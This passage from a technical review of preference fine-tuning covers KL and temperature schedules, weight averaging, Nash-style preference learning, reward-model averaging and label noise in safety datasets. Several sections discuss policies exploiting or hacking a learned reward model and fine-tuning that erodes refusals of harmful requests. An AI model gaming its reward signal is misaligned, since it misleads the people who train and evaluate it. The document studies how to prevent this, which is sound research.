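*KDRL* (2025) also got its best overall results with a linearly decreasing KL coefficient. But its penalty pulls the policy toward a stronger teacher model, so the schedule gradually shifts training from imitation to reward. The result is therefore weak evidence about penalties that pull the policy toward the original one.

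For DPO, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, compared fixed schedules with one that responds to training. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 19.2% with constant $\beta$, 19.7% with a linear schedule, 20.3% with an exponential one and 19.1% with a cosine one. These differences are small enough to be noise. Their own method scored 22.7%. If $m_k$ is the batch's average log-ratio gap before multiplication by $\beta$, the method updates

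$$\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k\,e^{-a(\beta_k m_k-z^*)}.$$

$\beta$ falls when the implicit reward gap $\beta_k m_k$ exceeds the target $z^*$ and rises when the gap is below it. The constant $a$ sets how fast $\beta$ changes, and the adjustment is stable near the target if $az^*$ is between 0 and 2. Adjusting $\beta$ this way prevents the gradient from fading as the policy learns to rank the pairs.

The method could help or hurt when labels are flipped. DPO gives flipped labels more relative weight as the implicit gap grows, so holding the average gap near $z^*$ limits that weight on typical pairs. But ordinary DPO stops widening the log-ratio gap once $\beta m$ matches the share of labels on each side, whereas if $\beta$ falls as $m$ grows, the policy can keep moving away from the reference. The win rates don't show which effect matters more under label noise.

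### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how varied the sampled responses are. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales, so a low temperature makes likely responses even more likely. If we treat each response as a single choice, a policy that refuses the phone prompt 83% of the time at temperature 1 refuses it 93% of the time at 0.6 and 71% at 1.8. The chance that a group of eight contains only refusals, and so produces no GRPO update, is 23% at temperature 1, 58% at 0.6 and 6% at 1.8.

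*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar problem in training code models. A temperature of 0.6 could make training fail when it left too little variety in the initial responses, while Qwen3 models trained stably even at 1.8. Raising the temperature in stages worked better than keeping it constant, but changing it continuously disturbed training, even over a few steps. The paper recommends either staged changes or a constant temperature based on how varied the initial responses are.

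### Varying the schedule and the noise together

None of these schedule experiments varied the amount or kind of label noise. Rad and colleagues varied the grader's errors, as did Zhu and Kang, but neither group compared learning-rate schedules. Estimates of how much decay helps against flipped labels in preference training therefore rest mostly on theory.

In the one-parameter example, quadrupling the variance of random noise raises the final variance from 0.053 to 0.21 at a constant learning rate, but only from 0.0044 to 0.018 with linear decay. The benefit of decay should therefore grow with the rate of random flips. If the errors are systematic, decay should bring runs with different seeds closer together without moving their average toward the correct policy.

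A convincing experiment would test several schedules, each with clean labels, random flips and systematic flips. It would tune the peak rate separately for each schedule and report the last checkpoint, since choosing the best one hides late noise and collapses. It would also use several batch sizes, runs long enough to level off, and many seeds if the expected differences are small. If paired runs vary as much as those of Singh and colleagues, reliably detecting a half-point difference would take about 100 pairs, while a handful would be enough to detect a collapse like the one in *Structure Over Scale*.

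## Averaging weights, policies and reward models

Instead of lowering the learning rate, a developer can keep it constant and average the weights from many steps, so training doesn't slow down. Random errors partly cancel in the average, but systematic errors don't.

### Averaging the steps of one run

Polyak-Ruppert averaging, which dates from around 1990, leaves training unchanged and returns the mean of the weights it passed through:

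$$\bar x_N=\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}x_t.$$

In the previous section's one-parameter example, the last iterate has a variance of 0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1. Each step keeps 90% of the previous deviation, so successive iterates are strongly correlated. Averaging 1,000 of them after the variance has settled reduces the variance as much as averaging about 53 independent ones, so their mean has a variance of about 0.001. A learning rate of $1/t$ gave the same variance, but that schedule works well only when it suits the strength of the pull $h$, whereas averaging doesn't require the developer to know $h$.

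An exponential moving average (EMA) gradually forgets early steps and needs only one extra copy of the weights:

$$e_t=(1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}+\alpha\,x_t.$$

With a new weight $\alpha$ of 0.01, the variance of the average is about 0.0046. On the phone prompt, refusal rates within one standard deviation of the fixed point range from 82% to 84% for the average, compared with 80% to 86% for the last iterate.

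If the noise has a mean of 0.5, both averages settle around −0.5, like the last iterate. Averaging all 1,000 steps lowers the mean squared distance from the correct point only from 0.303 to 0.251.

### The lag

An average also contains old weights, so it lags behind the policy while the policy is still changing. Without noise, the policy in this example goes from refusing 40% of the time to 83% after 50 steps. The flat average of the weights from those steps refuses 77% of the time, and the EMA only 57%. The EMA needs about 300 steps to reach 82%.

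The table extends the earlier comparison of schedules over 1,000 steps. The last column again gives the share of the initial error that remains in a parameter with a much weaker pull, $h=0.01$.

| Learning rate and weights used | Variance | Initial error left in the slow parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, last iterate | 0.053 | 37% |
| Constant, average of all steps | 0.001 | 63% |
| Constant, average of the last 200 steps | 0.0048 | 41% |
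| Constant, EMA with $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.0046 | 41% |
| Linear decay to zero, last iterate | 0.0044 | 61% |

The EMA has about as little noise as linear decay and makes much more progress on the slow parameter. It also doesn't require the developer to choose the run length in advance.

An average lags behind the final weights, which can make it look resistant to noise. In the earlier rDPO example, 300 steps on a single flipped label pushed the margin to 11.2. The average margin over those steps is only about 6, but it is still growing in the wrong direction. The average looks better because it reflects less training, as a model stopped early would. A fair test compares the average with both the final weights and an earlier checkpoint.

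### Correcting the lag

Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, treat the path of the weights as data from which to estimate the fixed point. They analyse a continuous-time version of the one-parameter example. In the notation used here, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below $s^2/(h^2N)$, and this one reaches that limit:

$$\hat x=\bar x_N+\frac{x_N-x_0}{\eta h N}.$$

The second term extrapolates in the direction the weights have moved. Substituting the update rule shows that the lag cancels exactly:

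$$\hat x=-\frac{1}{hN}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\xi_t.$$

Only the average error is left, so if the errors are biased, even the best estimate from the training path finds the wrong point.

The correction depends on $h$. If the developer's guess is half the true value, the correction is twice as large as it should be, and after 50 steps the estimate overshoots to 88% refusals. In a language model, $h$ becomes a matrix of curvatures that is far too large to store. Block and Zhang replace it with a single factor that shrinks over time, which gives their practical method, BEMA:

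1. Save the starting weights $\theta_0$ and begin the EMA $m$ there.
2. Every 400 steps or so, update the EMA with $m\leftarrow(1-w_t)\,m+w_t\theta_t$, where $w_t=(\rho+\gamma t)^{-\kappa}$.
3. Return $m+c_t(\theta_t-\theta_0)$, where $c_t=(\rho+\gamma t)^{-\nu}$.

The constants $\rho$ and $\gamma$ set the time scale, $\kappa$ controls how quickly the average discounts older weights, and a smaller $\nu$ makes the correction stronger. BEMA doesn't affect the training run, though it stores two extra copies of the weights.

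Block and Zhang tested BEMA mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned for two passes through a large instruction dataset, with two seeds per setting. They sampled 50 answers to each test question. BEMA with $\nu=0.2$ beat an ordinary EMA on reading comprehension, school maths and a set of high-school subjects. At $\nu=0.1$ the correction was too strong, and the reading score collapsed. The EMA improved more slowly than the unaveraged weights at first, as the theory predicts, but eventually reached a lower test loss.

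Averaging still helped when Block and Zhang lowered the learning rate during the run. The best results came from a constant rate with BEMA, which agrees with the table above. They call this preliminary evidence that averaging can replace learning-rate decay. Gains on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were smaller. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning without added label errors, so they don't show how BEMA performs with flipped preferences or a faulty grader.

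### Averaging weights and averaging policies

A developer can also average policies by picking one of several checkpoints at random for each response. The mixture's refusal rate equals the average of the checkpoints' refusal rates. Averaging the weights instead gives a single new network, whose behaviour may differ from the mixture's.

Mixing two checkpoints' policies and averaging their weights give nearly the same result when the checkpoints are close together. If the only weight is the log-odds of refusal and the checkpoints refuse 80% and 86% of the time, the mixture refuses 83.0% of the time and the weight average 83.2%. For checkpoints at 40% and 99%, the mixture refuses 70% of the time and the weight average 89%. In a real network the log-odds aren't linear in the weights, so averaging distant checkpoints can have less predictable results.

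Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, use the same approximation to explain why averaging checkpoints makes test scores steadier. If a score is roughly linear in the weights near a group of checkpoints, the averaged model's score is close to the group's average score. In seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, they found that individual answers kept switching between right and wrong late in pretraining, and that larger models weren't consistently steadier.

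For the 13-billion-parameter model, averaging neighbouring checkpoints raised the overall score from 0.477 to a reported high of 0.483 and reduced its standard deviation over the last fifth of training from 0.006 to 0.004. Majority voting among checkpoints had a similar effect on multiple-choice questions, but it requires running every checkpoint.

The linear approximation explains the smaller fluctuations but not the higher average, which must come from curvature. In the one-parameter example with a loss of $hx^2/2$, individual steps have an average loss of 0.026 once training has settled, while the parameter averaged over 1,000 steps has a loss of 0.0005. A linear approximation at the fixed point would predict no improvement, because the slope there is zero.

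### A reference policy that moves

An EMA can also serve as the reference in the KL penalty. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) train the policy as usual but penalise its distance from a running average of its own weights, so the reference follows the policy.

Their equations show what this does to the policy's movement. Let $g$ be the push from the reward, $F$ the sensitivity of the policy to its weights, and $\delta_t$ the gap between the current weights and the reference. Near the reference, the penalty's gradient is about $\beta F\delta_t$, so

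$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\alpha-\eta\beta F)\,\delta_t+\eta g.$$

If the push stays constant, the gap settles at $\eta g/(\alpha+\eta\beta F)$, and the policy keeps moving by

$$\eta g\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\eta\beta F}$$

per step. With a fixed reference, $\alpha$ is zero and the policy stops once the penalty balances the push. With a moving reference, the penalty limits the policy's speed but not the total distance it travels. The gap converges as long as $\eta\beta F$ is below $2-\alpha$ in every direction, and it oscillates on the way if $\eta\beta F$ is above $1-\alpha$.

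How far the policy should move depends on the reward. In the earlier example with disguised instructions, the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ and a fixed reference refuses 79% of the time. Suppose instead that the reference is an EMA of the policy's log-probabilities with $\alpha=0.01$, and that the policy reaches its optimum for the current reference at every update. After 100 updates, the policy has moved as far as the optimum for a fixed reference with $\beta=0.5$, and it refuses 83% of the time. The refusal rate falls to 42% after 300 updates and 0.2% after 900. The reference resets in the previous section have the same effect, but in jumps.

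Zhang and Ba tested tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2% with GRPO and a fixed reference, and 34.8% with an EMA reference. It rose to about 42% when they also computed the KL penalty more precisely, using the model's most likely next tokens instead of only the sampled one. About a third of the total gain therefore came from the EMA reference.

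A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. Accuracy with 16 attempts per problem also rose, which suggests that the extra movement didn't just make the model repeat a smaller set of solutions. Training all the weights still required some KL penalty to prevent collapse.

These results support letting the policy change more when the reward is fairly reliable. They don't cover the case where a learned reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data.

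### Preferences that form cycles

Averaging can help even without random noise if the preferences have no consistent ranking. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. One group prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and the third prefers A to C. Each group is indifferent between the two responses in every other pair. Overall, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with probability two thirds.

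The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, so a reward model gives all three responses the same score. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, one response scores slightly higher, and without a KL penalty the optimal policy always gives that response. A small change in group sizes can therefore switch the policy to a different response.

Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In this example, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time, and small changes in the groups move it only slightly.

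A policy trained against its own current responses may never settle if preferences form a cycle. Suppose B usually beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. A policy that mostly gives A will shift toward B, then C, then A again. The expected update is zero when the policy gives each response a third of the time, but a policy that starts elsewhere circles this equilibrium. With the standard multiplicative update, each finite step also moves it slightly farther away. The average of the successive policies can still converge to the equilibrium, because time spent on one side offsets time spent on the other.

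This guarantee applies to averaging policies, and averaging weights can give a different result. Suppose a cycling policy spends half its time giving A 98% of the time, a quarter giving B 98% of the time, and a quarter giving C 98% of the time. The mixture gives A about half the time and B and C about a quarter each. Averaging the log-probabilities instead gives 61%, 19% and 19%. Storing hundreds of language models to sample from the mixture is usually impractical, so researchers want methods whose last iterate converges.

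Label errors also affect an equilibrium differently from a ranking. Uniform random flips leave the unpenalised equilibrium unchanged, because they shrink every preference by the same factor. Systematic errors move it, sometimes in unexpected ways. If annotators overrate B against A, so that B wins five sixths of those comparisons instead of two thirds, the equilibrium shifts toward C, which beats B, and becomes 25% A, 25% B and 50% C.

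### Making the last policy converge

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which uses a KL penalty to damp the cycling. It first blends the current policy with the reference policy,

$$\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta},$$

and then raises the probability of responses that beat this blend:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

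With $\pi^*$ as the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game, they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+2\eta^2.$$

The first term shrinks the distance, and the second allows for overshoot. At a constant step size the bound levels off at $2\eta/\beta$. With $\eta_t=2/(\beta(t+2))$, it falls to $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ steps. At $\beta=0.1$, guaranteeing a KL of 0.01 still takes about 80,000 steps. The proof also assumes exact preference probabilities.

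The penalty also changes the equilibrium. In the three-response example, if the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ moves the equilibrium from equal thirds to about 63% A, 30% B and 7% C.

Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version on summaries, with a larger language model as judge. Blending the opponent policy 12.5% of the way toward the starting model beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons. They also tried using an EMA of past weights as the opponent, to approximate a mixture of past policies. The benefit of averaging depended heavily on how far back the average reached. The averaged policy beat the last iterate 66% of the time with the slower of two averages, but only 48% of the time with the faster one.

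Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, counter the outward movement by looking ahead. They represent the policy by one parameter $\theta_y$ per response, its log-probability up to a constant. Let $P\pi$ be the list of each response's win rates against policy $\pi$, and let $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ be the errors in estimating them. Each update has two parts:

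$$\theta'=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta\,(P\pi_t+\epsilon),$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta\,(P\pi'+\epsilon').$$

The first line takes a trial step. The second returns to the starting point and takes the real step, using the win rates against the trial policy $\pi'$. If the policy is about to overshoot, these win rates turn the real step inward.

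The errors must average zero and be independent across responses. If their variance is at most $s^2$ (strictly, a sub-Gaussian bound) and there are $|Y|$ possible responses, then for a small enough step size

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\le(1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\frac{4s^2\log(3|Y|)}{\beta}.$$

The first term vanishes at a steady rate, but the second doesn't depend on the step size. With three responses, $\beta=0.1$ and win rates estimated from 25 comparisons each, $s^2$ is at most 0.01 and the residual is 0.88. This guarantee is weak because the KL divergence between a uniform policy and one with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% is only 0.51.

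The residual is only an upper limit, so lowering the learning rate may still help. If small deviations behave as in the one-parameter example, the noise floor shrinks with the step size and is already near 0.002 at the largest step size the theorem allows. For the KL in the opposite direction, Zhou and colleagues' residual grows as the step size shrinks, because $\eta$ is in the denominator. That probably reflects the method of proof more than how training behaves. Using more comparisons per estimate reduces both residuals, but only if the errors average zero.

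The theorem applies directly only to small problems because it requires a step size $\eta\le1/(\beta+2|Y|+1)$, which would be effectively zero for a language model with its many possible responses. The practical version instead trains a neural network with an online form of the IPO loss.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from a safety dataset, using a second Gemma model to provide the preferences. Their best checkpoint beat the reference policy in 77.4% of comparisons, while Nash-MD reached 72.9%. Online mirror descent, for which they cite a guarantee only for the average policy, reached 72.8%, so cycling doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much. The model that supplied the training preferences also judged the results, so the test can't detect responses that exploit that model's mistakes.

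Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, remove the KL penalty that pulls the policy toward the reference. Their method reuses the previous win rates as the look-ahead, and they prove that its last iterate converges after an initial period of oscillation. But the proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. This condition holds for the three-response cycle but fails for any prompt with a response that people clearly reject.

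### Averaging reward models

Averaging over one run can't correct a faulty reward model, but averaging several reward models may remove some of their faults. Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) attribute reward hacking in *WARM* partly to inconsistent preference labels and partly to policies moving away from the labelled responses. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, and averaged their weights. Starting from the same model matters because the weights of separately pretrained networks don't correspond.

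On summarisation, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more reward models also delayed the point at which further training made the policy worse. When the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels, the weight average memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an average of the models' predictions. *WARM* reports that averaging predictions didn't improve robustness to label noise.

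A two-layer model shows how averaging weights can differ from averaging predictions. A feature affects the score through the product of two weights, one in each layer. Both weights are 1 in runs that learn the feature and 0 in the others. If a share $p$ of the runs learn it, averaging predictions gives the feature a strength of $p$, while averaging weights gives it $p\times p=p^2$. If one run in six learns a quirk from a few wrong labels, the quirk has a strength of 0.17 after averaging predictions and 0.03 after averaging weights. A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength either way.

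That last case includes biases in the labels. If all six reward models score the disguised instructions at 3, their average is also 3. Montti, in *Search Engine Journal*, quotes the paper's caveat that the method doesn't remove all "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data."

The Gaussian formulas from the section on the KL penalty can be used to roughly estimate the gain from averaging reward models. Suppose each model has true-reward and error variances of 1, and half of the error variance is common to all the models. Averaging the scores of six models lowers the error variance to 0.58, which raises the true gain at a KL of 4 from 2.0 to 2.25. An unlimited number of models would raise it only to 2.31. Models trained on the same labels probably share much of their error, so training some of them on different annotators' labels may help more than adding models that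 differ only in their random seed.

### Merging trained policies

WARP, a 2024 method from some of the same researchers, averages policies' weights at three stages:

1. Train several policies by reinforcement learning, each with an EMA of its own weights as the reference.
2. Merge them by spherical interpolation, which averages the directions of their weight changes while preserving the length. Ordinary averaging of two equally long changes at right angles would shorten them by 29%.
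3. Move the merged weights part of the way back toward the starting model, then use the result as the starting point for another round.

In experiments with Gemma models, the researchers reported higher rewards at the same KL than with existing methods. These rewards come from a reward model, which could still give high scores to bad responses.

The third stage works somewhat like choosing a larger $\beta$ after training. If log-probabilities change in proportion to the change in weights, keeping a fraction $\lambda$ of the weight change turns $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ into $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, up to normalisation. On the phone prompt with a correct reward gap of 2, a policy trained at $\beta=0.5$ refuses 97% of the time. Moving it halfway back to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ lowers this to 83%, the same rate as the optimal policy for $\beta=1$.

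The same step could partly repair a policy that has exploited its reward model. In the example with disguised instructions, keeping 16% of the change from training at $\beta=0.1$ would raise refusals from 0.2% to about 84%. The developer would need human judgements to choose the 16%, because the reward model's score keeps falling as the policy moves back toward the reference. Real networks follow this approximation less closely the further the policy is from the reference.

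WARP did poorly in a later test on a different kind of task, Zhang and Ba's search experiment, where it reached 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO and 5.9% before training. They attribute this to its KL penalty, which penalises each token for how far the rest of the response departs from the reference. Their own method also uses an EMA reference but penalises each token only for its own departure, and it outperformed GRPO. The test is therefore stronger evidence against that form of the penalty on long tasks than against averaging. It also measured only task accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result about reward at a given KL.

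## How noise shows up in safety fine-tuning

Safety examples are often a small part of a preference dataset, so most of their labels can be wrong while the overall flip rate stays low. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have flipped labels, a rate of 10%. If 500 of the pairs concern safety and 300 of those are flipped, the rate is 60% on safety pairs and 7.4% on the rest. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$, which scales the signal, is 0.85 on ordinary pairs and −0.2 on safety pairs. Training on these labels would improve the model's ordinary answers while teaching it to prefer harmful ones.

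Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy can select a less safe model when the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels. On 10,000 held-out pairs with these errors, a model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with 9,000 labels. A model that ranks ordinary pairs correctly but reverses every safety pair agrees with 9,100, because it matches 300 of the safety labels instead of 200.

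An audit has to sample the safety pairs separately. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the estimated flip rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell a rate of 60% from one of 50%.

### Safer is not the same as safe

Safety labels can mislead even when annotators compare the responses correctly. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses in two popular preference datasets as safe or unsafe. The model classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.

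Neither figure is a flip rate. Kumar and colleagues also report how many pairs have a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and the other combinations follow by subtraction.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

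Only the last row contains clearly reversed safety labels. Among pairs with exactly one safe response, the label favours the unsafe one about 2% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF and 19% in HH-RLHF. Most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs have two unsafe responses, by Kumar and colleagues' own counts, although they call the dataset's labels "effectively inverted".

HH-RLHF has a different problem, because many of its labels record which response was more helpful rather than safer. In one example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the preferred reply offers to help while the rejected one refuses.

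*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains many unsafe pairs, probably because its prompts cover 19 categories of harm and its responses come from Llama models that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, without separate safety training. Annotators recorded which response in each pair was more helpful, which was less harmful, and whether each one was safe. Developers can use the safety labels to remove pairs with two unsafe responses, but they can't identify those pairs from the comparisons alone.

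Comparing two unsafe responses can reduce refusals even if the label is correct. Suppose the reference policy refuses the phone prompt 40% of the time, gives vague instructions 30% of the time and gives detailed instructions 30% of the time. Annotators correctly mark the vague instructions as less harmful. If each response has its own adjustable score, DPO raises the score of the vague response and lowers that of the detailed one by the same amount. At $\beta=1$, an implicit reward gap of 2 results in 62% vague instructions, 8% detailed instructions and 30% refusals, so the share of unsafe responses rises from 60% to 70%.

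Imitating the chosen responses can do more damage. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the chosen responses from a smaller release, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The share of test prompts that drew an unsafe response rose from 32% to 71%. DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 21%, so the comparisons still contained useful information.

The effect of fine-tuning on noisy safety data also depends on the starting model. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) warned that preferred responses in safety data are often toxic and barely safer than the rejected ones. Yet when they fine-tuned Alpaca, an older model, on the preferred responses, its harmfulness score fell from 1.36 to −0.35. Imitating preferred responses can make a model more or less harmful, depending on whether it starts out behaving better or worse than the data. Their method uses no human-preferred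 responses. It trains the model away from rejected responses and replaces the preferred response with several of the model's own samples, so a single harmful sample has less influence.

### What training on filtered data did

Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, leaving 10,931 of 92,840. They trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions whose safety training others had removed. Standard DPO reduced the average harmful response rate on three sets of harmful requests from 85% to 23.5%.

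Their own method, Staged-Competence, reduced it to 9.9%. It scores each pair by whether the model's own answer is closer to the safe response or the unsafe one, then trains from the easiest pairs to the hardest in three stages. The policy at the end of each stage becomes the reference for the next. Resetting the reference this way has much the same effect as a smaller $\beta$, so it could account for some of the gain. However, a method with resets but no ordering inside each stage reduced it only to 19.1%, while gradual ordering without resets reduced it to 13.8%.

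None of these runs shows how much the filtering helped, because Kumar and colleagues didn't train on the unfiltered data. The nearest comparison is with 45,175 pairs they built from BeaverTails, a related dataset with safety labels for each response. After standard DPO on those pairs, the Llama model still gave harmful responses 72% of the time and the Qwen model 59%, compared with 22% and 38% after training on the smaller filtered set. The Llama model also ranked only about 63% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 89% for the filtered set. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, but that set also has almost ten pairs per prompt and covers different prompts, so noise may not be the only reason for the worse results.

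The filter also makes mistakes. In a sample of 200 model responses, people disagreed with GPT-4o-mini on 13 of the 100 it had labeled safe and on only one of the 100 it had labeled unsafe. If it makes similar mistakes on the datasets, some of the chosen responses that passed the filter are still harmful.

### Adding random flips to safety data

Liu and colleagues randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several losses. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of 798 test prompts that drew a response the MD-Judge classifier labeled unsafe. They also measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen response. Before this training, the model had an attack success rate of 73.3% and a win rate of 40.2%.

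| Method | Attack success, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Win rate, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| rDPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

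With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO keeps only about a quarter of the reduction in attack success that it achieved with the original labels. rDPO keeps half, Dr. DPO about three quarters, and CompassDPO 85%. In percentage points, though, rDPO loses the least, because its original reduction was small.

CompassDPO's lead over DPO is 44 points with no added flips and grows only to 47 with them. The original labels may contain errors that CompassDPO handles better, or DPO may have trained too little, since all the methods used the same learning rate for one pass through the data. On Qwen2.5-7B without added flips, attack success was 32% with cDPO, 21% with DPO and 5% with rDPO. This order is consistent with stronger preferences making the model safer, because cDPO weakens them and rDPO strengthens them. rDPO's advantage may therefore come partly from strengthening preferences rather than from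 correcting errors.

The absolute rates also depend on the classifier. Under a second classifier, DPO's attack success rate with no added flips was 19% instead of 57%, but CompassDPO was still the safest at every flip rate. The flip experiment used one small model and has no error bars. Beating the chosen response is weak evidence of safety, because that response may itself be harmful.

### How CompassDPO limits individual pairs

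Liu and colleagues show that a small share of pairs can dominate DPO's updates when the policy ranks them against their labels. If 10% of pairs have a margin of −2, the rest have a margin of 2, and all are equally sensitive to the model's weights, the 10% contribute at least six times as much squared gradient as the other 90% combined. CompassDPO limits the influence of pairs ranked against their labels in two steps, one for the direction of their updates and one for the size.

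The step for direction begins after 30% of training, when the margins are more reliable. It mixes in the loss for the opposite label, as cDPO does, but with a separate mixing weight for each pair. Only the pairs with the most negative margins get a positive mixing weight, and the average weight over a batch can't exceed 0.3. In a batch of eight with margins of −4 and −3.5 and six positive margins, the two negative pairs get mixing weights of 1 and 0.6. The update from the first almost vanishes, and the gradient weight on the second falls from 0.97 to 0.37.

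The step that handles loss size finds the 70th percentile $\tau$ of the losses in the batch and replaces each loss $\ell$ above it with $(1-\lambda)\ell+\lambda\tau$. The weight $\lambda$ grows with the excess over $\tau$, up to 1, where the pair no longer contributes its own gradient. Liu and colleagues call this a soft cap, but it can be severe, since their default settings allow an average $\lambda$ of up to 0.87 among the capped pairs when margins are near zero.

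Used alone, this cap helped more than the control of direction. Removing the high-loss pairs made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model slightly safer, but also less capable and more likely to refuse harmless requests, so some of those pairs are evidently useful. CompassDPO also led to more refusals of harmless requests than DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO, so part of its safety gain may come from refusing more often in general.

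CompassDPO uses the policy's own ranking to identify suspicious labels. In one Llama run, it applied the mixed loss to 1,469 examples, and a separate reward model disagreed with the label on 1,328 of them. That supports using the policy's ranking when most labels on a topic are correct. If 300 of 500 safety pairs had flipped labels, though, CompassDPO would have the same weakness as RE-PO. The policy could learn the wrong ranking, and both steps would then weaken the 200 correct labels.

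Liu and colleagues concentrated flips in the early part of training, before direction control begins. This did more harm than spreading the same flips evenly, especially at high flip rates, but CompassDPO still beat DPO. They didn't test flips concentrated on one topic.

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, also vary the smoothing in cDPO from pair to pair, using the model's internal representations to estimate confidence in each label. On three safety benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with their method gave toxic responses 21.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% after DPO. The method also trains on newly sampled responses, so the confidence estimates may not account for all of the improvement. As printed, their formula uses the probability that the chosen response is better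 as the flip rate, which would reverse the most confident labels. They presumably mean one minus that probability.

### Losing refusals without flipped labels

Safety fine-tuning can reduce refusals even when the labels are correct. The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The paper shows that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse can make it comply. The effect comes mainly from pairs whose two responses are similar.

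A model with one shared feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature measures how strongly a response refuses, with a value of 1 for a gentle refusal, 2 for a blunt one and −1 for a harmful answer. The model initially gives these responses 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, and annotators correctly prefer the gentle refusal to the blunt one. Lowering the feature's weight by 1 widens the gentle refusal's log-probability lead over the blunt one, so the DPO loss falls. But the harmful answer's rate rises to 86%, while the gentle refusal's falls to 12% and the blunt one's to 2%. A real model has many features and can separate the two refusals in other ways, so the effect is usually less extreme.

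*Unintentional Unalignment* proposes a similarity score, CHES, that uses the model's internal representations to find the pairs responsible for displacement. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals in its experiments. The filter in Kumar and colleagues' newer study may have a similar benefit, because it removes the 85% of HH-RLHF pairs in which both responses are safe. They didn't measure displacement, so this is only a possible explanation for their results.

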